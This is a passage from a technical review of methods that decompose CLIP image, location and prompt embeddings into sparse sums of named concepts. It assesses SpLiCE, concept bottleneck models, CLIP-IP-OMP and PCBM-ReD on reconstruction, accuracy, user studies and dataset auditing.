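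The percentages can be as sensitive to small changes as the Lasso's choice between synonyms. Suppose the embeddings in a cluster each have length 1 and their average has length 0.5. With 512 dimensions, the paper's formula then gives a concentration of about 341. If two equally common clusters have this concentration, and an image's cosine similarity to one centre is 0.01 higher than to the other, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(3.41), or about 30 to 1. The image gets 97 per cent for the closer cluster and 3 per cent for the other, and a slight change in its embedding could reverse the two. A reader can therefore tell from a figure such as 99.66 per cent which centre is closest, but very little about how much closer it is than the next.

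## What the experiments show about accuracy, readability and use

A short code can be useful even if some of its words are unreliable. A classifier can work with just enough information to tell the classes apart, and someone summarising thousands of photographs can average out many of the errors in single explanations. Unreliable words are a bigger problem for someone reading one explanation, who relies on the words themselves and can't average out the errors.

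### Word vectors against random vectors

To test how much the words matter, Bhalla and colleagues replaced them with unnamed vectors. They compared SpLiCE's vocabulary with 15,000 random directions and with two learned dictionaries of 15,000 vectors each, one from COCO's images and one from its captions. The learning procedure adjusted the vectors and the sparse codes together to reconstruct the embeddings as closely as possible. For each dictionary, the researchers measured the rebuilt image embeddings' cosine similarity to the originals and their zero-shot accuracy.

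The words often reconstructed the embeddings no better than random directions did, but their zero-shot accuracy was far higher than that of random directions and also higher than that of the learned dictionaries.

Random directions reconstruct an embedding surprisingly well because there are so many to choose from. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between an embedding and a random direction is typically about 0.04 in absolute value, but the ten closest of 15,000 average about 0.15. The sum of those ten has a similarity of about 0.44 to the embedding, and the sum of the closest twenty has about 0.55. A cosine similarity in this range is therefore no evidence that the concept vectors are meaningful.

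Zero-shot accuracy depends on much less of the embedding. Class k beats class l when

z · (t_k − t_l) > 0

so only the components of z along the differences between class vectors matter. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, whose differences span at most 99 dimensions. The other 413 have no effect on the prediction, however badly the sum reproduces them. The class vectors come from the same text encoder as the word vectors, so a sum of words is likely to preserve the directions in which the classes differ. A sum of random vectors has no such tendency.

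Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the semantic content of an embedding, and that most of what the sum misses is non-semantic, such as camera orientation. But the sum could also be missing content that people care about but the vocabulary can't express, such as the name of a species or the number of dogs. Zero-shot accuracy can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it depends on only a small part of the embedding.

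The vocabulary experiments give some support to each explanation. Using only the 5,000 most frequent words instead of 10,000 lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 but left the cosine similarity unchanged. If missing words were the main problem, we would expect the larger vocabulary to reconstruct the embeddings better. However, the added entries were all single words, so this test provides little evidence about longer phrases or relations between objects. Adding the class names improved results on ImageNet, which shows that the general vocabulary lacked some nameable content.

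Examining the residual would be a better test. One could train classifiers to predict the species, the number of objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera angle from it. If only lighting and camera angle were predictable, the non-semantic explanation would look right. If the residual also revealed the species, one could add species names to the dictionary and decompose the images again with the same number of concepts. An improvement would show that the vocabulary was at fault rather than the small number of concepts in each sum.

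Another test would be to compare photographs of one scene under different lighting. If lighting belongs to the non-semantic part, the photographs should have nearly identical codes, and their embeddings should differ mostly in the residuals.

### Accuracy with 20 to 35 concepts

When SpLiCE rebuilds embeddings from 20 to 35 concepts, which is close to a readable number, they lose zero to nine percentage points of zero-shot accuracy. The table gives Bhalla and colleagues' results.

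| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (objects, ten classes) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 (everyday photographs) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The loss is largest on VOC2007. Its photographs often show several objects, so a short list of concepts has more to cover, which may explain the larger loss. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern, since SUN397 has 397 classes and lost only one point.

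With 512 concepts per image, the loss of accuracy disappears. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is 0.768, compared with 0.750 for the original embeddings. On ImageNet, it is 0.552 for both. But a sum of 512 vectors chosen from 15,000 can reproduce almost any embedding, so we would expect this result whatever the vectors stood for.

Sums of word vectors also work for search. Bhalla and colleagues searched sets of 1,024 COCO images and their captions, and checked whether the correct match was in the top one, five or ten results. The word dictionary beat all the alternatives when the codes were very sparse, but above 30 concepts, the dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding an image from its caption. This is further evidence that longer sums of words leave out something useful that other vectors can represent.

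The earlier results for centring, negative weights and GPT-3's concepts come from ablation experiments, which change one part of a method at a time. They support SpLiCE's design, but accuracy and reconstruction, two of the three measures, were evaluated only on CIFAR-100, whose images are just 32 pixels wide.

The results with linear probes are much less informative. Scores barely changed with the number of concepts, so they can't show how many concepts an explanation needs. On CIFAR-100, a probe trained and tested on SpLiCE's embeddings scored 0.95 with 3, 6, 23 and 117 concepts. A probe trained on the original embeddings scored 0.96 or 0.97 on SpLiCE's embeddings with the same numbers of concepts, and 0.97 on the original embeddings. On MIT States, a set of photographs of objects in different states, every score was between 0.882 and 0.884.

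Perhaps the scores barely change because classification is easy even with a very sparse code. There are more than 500 billion ways to choose three concepts from 15,000, far more than are needed to distinguish 100 classes. The level of the CIFAR-100 scores is also puzzling. Gong and colleagues report 87.48 per cent for a linear probe on that dataset with a larger CLIP model, so the two papers' scores may not measure the same thing.

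### What readers think of the explanations

Bhalla and colleagues ran a user study comparing SpLiCE with label-free concept bottleneck models and with IP-OMP. The study used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs that the models had classified correctly. Participants saw the six most important concepts from each of two methods and rated them from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction, and informativeness. They significantly preferred SpLiCE for relevance to the image and for informativeness, at a threshold of p = 0.01.

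The report on the study doesn't give the number of participants. It also doesn't claim a significant preference on relevance to the prediction, so the result supports SpLiCE more as a description of pictures than as an explanation of decisions. The methods differed in vocabulary as well as in how they selected concepts. SpLiCE used common caption words, while the others used phrases from GPT-3, some of which describe things a photograph can't show. Participants may therefore have preferred SpLiCE only for its vocabulary.

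A more basic problem is that the participants could see the photograph but not the model's calculations. A good caption would score well even if its author had never consulted the model. High ratings therefore show that an explanation fits the picture, but not that it fits the embedding.

To test their classifier, PCBM-ReD, Gong and colleagues had 39 volunteers rate its explanations and those of two alternatives. The alternatives were PCBM-ReD without its concept-filtering step and LaBo, which uses concepts that a language model writes without seeing the images. Each volunteer saw ten correctly classified images with three concepts each, and judged whether the concepts were visible features, described the image faithfully, and had a clear causal link to the predicted class.

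PCBM-ReD had the best ratings overall, but LaBo was rated higher on photographs of food. Gong and colleagues suggest that their image-description model was poor at describing a dish without naming it, whereas LaBo's language model could list ingredients and cooking methods. The question about causal links has the same weakness as the earlier study, because volunteers can judge whether a link between "orange beak" and a bird species sounds plausible but not whether the classifier used it.

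Neither user study tested how many concepts a person can take in. Participants saw only six concepts in one study and three in the other, all excerpts from longer explanations, so their ratings are weak evidence about a full list of 20. The recommendation of 10 to 30 concepts is still based mainly on a 2022 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the source of the 32-concept limit that Bhalla and colleagues cite.

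It would be more useful to show participants several explanations and then ask them to predict something, such as how the model will classify a new photograph or whether it has made a mistake. Both studies left out misclassified images, which are the ones people most need explained.

### Classifying from the code

The most direct way to make a classifier depend on named concepts is to have it predict the class from concept scores alone, as in the concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A user can trace a prediction back to the concepts, correct a wrong score by hand and see how the prediction changes.

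The original version needed training images that people had labelled with every concept. The label-free version instead uses concepts from GPT-3 and similarity scores from CLIP. It penalises the classifier's coefficients so that each class depends on only a few concepts, which are the same for every image of the class. CLIP-IP-OMP, the classifier of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, selects a few concepts separately for each image. For a snow leopard photographed behind a fence, it selected "a fence" and "a cell" as well as "spotted or striped fur", then gave the words for the enclosure smaller coefficients than the words for the animal.

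In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each explanation length to measure how length affects accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy was about 63 per cent with 9 concepts and levelled off at about 70 per cent with around 50. A user who wants a readable explanation can therefore use 9 concepts instead of 50 and lose only about seven percentage points of accuracy.

For a given explanation length, CLIP-IP-OMP was more accurate than variational information pursuit, a method that learns which questions to ask, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the scene dataset Places365. It was about equal on CIFAR-100 and worse on CUB, a dataset of bird species. CLIP-IP-OMP's early choices were more informative because they depended on the photograph, whereas variational information pursuit always starts with the same question. Its weakness on birds probably comes from selecting concepts that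 reconstruct the embedding. Two species may differ in a small patch of colour that contributes little to the embedding but distinguishes them.

On Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CLIP-IP-OMP was about as accurate as the label-free bottleneck model, with much shorter explanations. However, the length for CLIP-IP-OMP is the number of concepts selected for the image, while the length for the bottleneck model is the average number of nonzero coefficients per class.

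These explanations can help when the classifier is wrong. In one example, it labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, with "acoustic guitar" as its second choice. The positive concepts were "a guitar case", "a small, handheld instrument", "music" and "equipment", none of which distinguishes the two kinds of guitar. The user learns that the code lacks the necessary detail and that adding a concept such as "sound hole" might help.

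PCBM-ReD, short for Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model via Representation Decomposition, is a 2026 method from Gong and colleagues that aims to lose almost no accuracy. It takes its concepts from the image encoder instead of asking a language model what each class looks like:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings of the dataset.
2. For each vector it learns, take the 20 images with the highest activations and have a vision-language model describe them.
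3. Have a language model summarise the descriptions as ten candidate concepts, score each from 1 to 10, and keep those with more than 6.
4. From these candidates, add one concept at a time, each time choosing the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of sample images.
5. Decompose each image embedding with orthogonal matching pursuit, discard the residual and train a linear classifier on the sum.

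In the third step, the language model is instructed to give low scores to concepts that are not visible or that describe an unrelated background. This excludes concepts like "salty flavor", which is in CLIP-IP-OMP's vocabulary. The fourth step skips any concept whose vector is a weighted sum of the vectors already chosen.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 11 classification tasks. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of LaBo and a linear probe on the image encoder's output.

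| Task | Linear probe | PCBM-ReD | LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks | 87.38 | 86.97 | 85.72 |
| ImageNet | 83.90 | 84.48 | 83.97 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 84.54 | 84.80 | 81.90 |
| Aircraft models | 64.03 | 62.95 | 61.42 |
| Skin tumours | 83.18 | 81.39 | 81.39 |
| Satellite images | 94.98 | 93.31 | 91.22 |

On average, PCBM-ReD's accuracy is only 0.41 points below the linear probe's, and it is slightly higher on ImageNet and CUB. PCBM-ReD has no advantage over LaBo on skin tumours, and Gong and colleagues suspect this is because general-purpose models lack the medical vocabulary to describe the images. Without training on the tasks, PCBM-ReD averages 69.73 per cent, compared with 69.69 per cent for CLIP itself.

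But these results come from codes with many nonzero weights. Gong and colleagues searched for the best number starting from 650. Embeddings from this CLIP model have 768 numbers, and the fourth step can keep at most 768 concepts because none may be a weighted sum of the others. With at least 650 nonzero weights, an image therefore uses about 85 per cent or more of the largest possible dictionary. Such a code is close to the embedding written in different coordinates, so it is unsurprising that its accuracy is almost the same as CLIP's.

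Experiments with smaller dictionaries on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB provide more relevant evidence. Accuracy was reasonable with a dictionary of 50 concepts and had nearly levelled off at 300. Even 50 concepts are more than people can comfortably read, although the ones that contribute most to the classifier's output may account for much of its decision.

The displayed concepts can also be less specific than they appear. "An animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top three concepts for both a photograph of a cockerel and one of a Tibetan terrier. Volunteers who saw only one of the photographs might not notice that the method uses the same phrase for a bird and a dog.

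### Auditing a dataset

Bhalla and colleagues decompose every image in a class and average the weights to list the class's most typical concepts. An auditor can use this list to learn what a collection of images contains, especially anything nobody intended, without concept labels or a guess about what might be wrong.

In CIFAR-100's "woman" class, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. In the "man" class, the only clothing-related words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partially undressed. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to treat swimwear as a sign that a person is a woman.

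An average weight doesn't show how common a concept is. A weight of 0.3 on "swimwear" in 70 of 600 images gives an average of 0.035, and so does a weight of 0.035 in every image. The paper also plots the distribution of individual weights on swimwear and underwear concepts for both classes, which helps distinguish such cases.

Other audits found patterns in the image backgrounds. In CIFAR-100, "desert" was more prominent for camels than for kangaroos. In ImageNet, "lilac flowers" was a typical concept for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the monarch photographs in the validation set showed purple flowers. A model that relied on the flowers could fail on a butterfly on a tree trunk.

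Averaged codes can also reveal changes between collections, as they did for convertibles and yellow cars in Stanford Cars. On Waterbirds, Bhalla and colleagues measured the distances between the average codes of the training, validation and test images. For landbirds, the training average was 0.0182 away from each of the other two, which were 0.005 apart. This matches the dataset's design, in which backgrounds are far more misleading in the training images than in the others. Someone who received such a dataset without documentation could use these distances as a warning that good training results may not carry over.

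This is the most convincing use of the method, because a person can check each finding by looking at the pictures. If "swimwear" had been an error, someone could have discovered it by looking through the 600 images for an hour. Looking at the pictures also reveals cases where the code reflects CLIP more than the dataset, as with the word "doll" for photographs of people in kimonos. Averaging would not remove that kind of error, because it affects many images in the same direction.

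Checking the pictures exposes false alarms but not missed biases. A bias that no words in the vocabulary describe will not appear on the list, and Bhalla and colleagues don't measure how many known biases the audits miss. They also don't compare the audits with a simpler method, such as ranking all 15,000 words by their average similarity to a class. That ranking requires no regression and might also have included swimwear near the top, though probably among many near-synonyms for "woman".

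### Embeddings of places

A location encoder takes a latitude and a longitude and returns an embedding of the place. Researchers use these embeddings to predict variables such as temperature or air quality. An embedding of this kind doesn't correspond to a single image, so it is especially hard to know what it represents. In June 2026, *What's in an Earth Embedding?* applied SpLiCE to four location encoders.

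The method requires text vectors in the same space as the location embeddings. GeoCLIP already had them because it was trained to match locations to CLIP's image embeddings. For the other three encoders, the researchers kept the location encoder fixed and trained a text encoder to match it, using 10.5 million captioned satellite images. The dictionary contained 2,000 frequent nouns from those captions. The table gives averages for 100,000 random points on land.

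| Encoder | Training data | Concepts per location | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | Flickr photographs | 8.2 | 0.435 |
| SatCLIP | Satellite images | 9.1 | 0.360 |
| Climplicit | Climate variables | 9.1 | 0.299 |
| CSP-fMoW | Satellite images | 15.4 | 0.442 |

For places that people often visit, the similarities ranged from 0.331 to 0.462. SatCLIP's embeddings have 256 numbers, and adding the nine closest of 2,000 random directions would give a higher similarity, about 0.48. So, as with photographs, evidence that the words capture meaningful structure has to come from something other than reconstruction, although *What's in an Earth Embedding?* treats values well above zero as a sign of such structure.

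How well the selected words described a place varied by model and location. For Paris, GeoCLIP's concepts were specific, while SatCLIP's described the general land cover. This fits their training data, since GeoCLIP learned from photographs, which show street-level detail, and SatCLIP from satellite images, which show terrain. In Siberia, which people photograph much less, GeoCLIP's list included "tundra" along with general words unrelated to geography. Climplicit's words made some sense for the Sahara but less for Paris, and CSP-fMoW's were generally hard to interpret. Cutting the dictionary to about 200 geographic words makes every explanation sound geographic, even when a word is wrong for the place. With this smaller dictionary, GeoCLIP's list for the Sahara included "desert" and "wadi", while SatCLIP's included "orchard" and "butte".

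The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on three of the encoders, with an average of 20 active vectors per location. On the random land points, the autoencoders explained 96 per cent of the variance in SatCLIP's embeddings and 92 per cent in Climplicit's, but only 52 per cent in GeoCLIP's. Short sums can therefore reproduce SatCLIP's and Climplicit's embeddings very well, but not with this vocabulary. Some of the learned vectors for Climplicit had a clear meaning, such as rainforest in the Amazon basin or desert in Australia. At least for these encoders, the vocabulary lacks content that people could name. The imperfect match between the text and location spaces may also explain part of the vocabulary's lower accuracy, since the autoencoders did not have to map between the two.

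### Learned prompts

Prompt learning starts from a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and replaces the words around the class name with vectors that are trained to improve accuracy. The learned prompt often works better than the sentence, but people can't read it. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) decomposed each class's text embedding into a list of words before and after training, then compared the two lists. The modality gap is not a problem because the embeddings and the dictionary both come from the text encoder.

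CoOp, a prompt-learning method, improved accuracy on all 11 datasets tested, using 16 training images per class. The largest gain was 60.3 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten after training. Another 6.8 fell below rank 100, and 6.8 words rose into the top ten from below rank 100. The number that stayed was 3.1 for pet breeds and 0.3 for EuroSAT.

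The new words are often hard to explain. For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered. For a 2012 Fiat 500 convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" kept their high ranks, but "poles" and "typewriter" rose.

The learned prompts needed about 450 nonzero weights to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the top ten words are only a small part of the sum and do not show that the prompt now refers to baseball. Kamiya and colleagues warn that 450 terms are not a concise explanation, and that correlated words can replace one another even when the embedding changes little. They did not test whether removing a word's contribution changes the classifier's predictions.

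To compare whole codes, they rescaled the weights before and after learning to sum to 1, giving distributions P and Q, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum, over all words, of P's weight times the logarithm of the ratio of P's weight to M's. The divergence is zero when the two codes are the same and largest when they have no words in common. Datasets with larger changes tended to have larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64 (p = 0.035). Kamiya and colleagues call this association exploratory because there are only 11 datasets and one of them, EuroSAT, is an extreme case.

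The measure also does not account for similarity in meaning between words. If all the weight moved from "farmland" to "cropland", the divergence would reach its maximum even though the meaning had hardly changed. Grouping related words before the comparison would reduce this problem.

Kamiya and colleagues also offer a geometric reason why training might favour new words. Let f be the image embedding, z the current text embedding of its class and s their cosine similarity, with f and z of length 1. Slightly raising the weight of concept c changes the similarity in proportion to

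f · c − s(z · c)

If c points the same way as z, the two terms cancel, because adding more of c only makes the sum longer. A concept helps most if it resembles the image in a way that the current prompt does not. For a satellite photograph of a field, more weight on "farmland" may help little when "farmland" already dominates the prompt. However, CoOp adjusts the prompt's vectors, not these weights, so the formula suggests a tendency but doesn't explain why "baseman" in particular moved up.

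If the training were repeated with different example images and "defend" and "baseman" appeared again, they would reflect something consistent in what CoOp learns about cropland, even if the words describe it poorly. If other odd words replaced them, most of the change in words would come from chance in the training or from how the regression selects among similar vectors.
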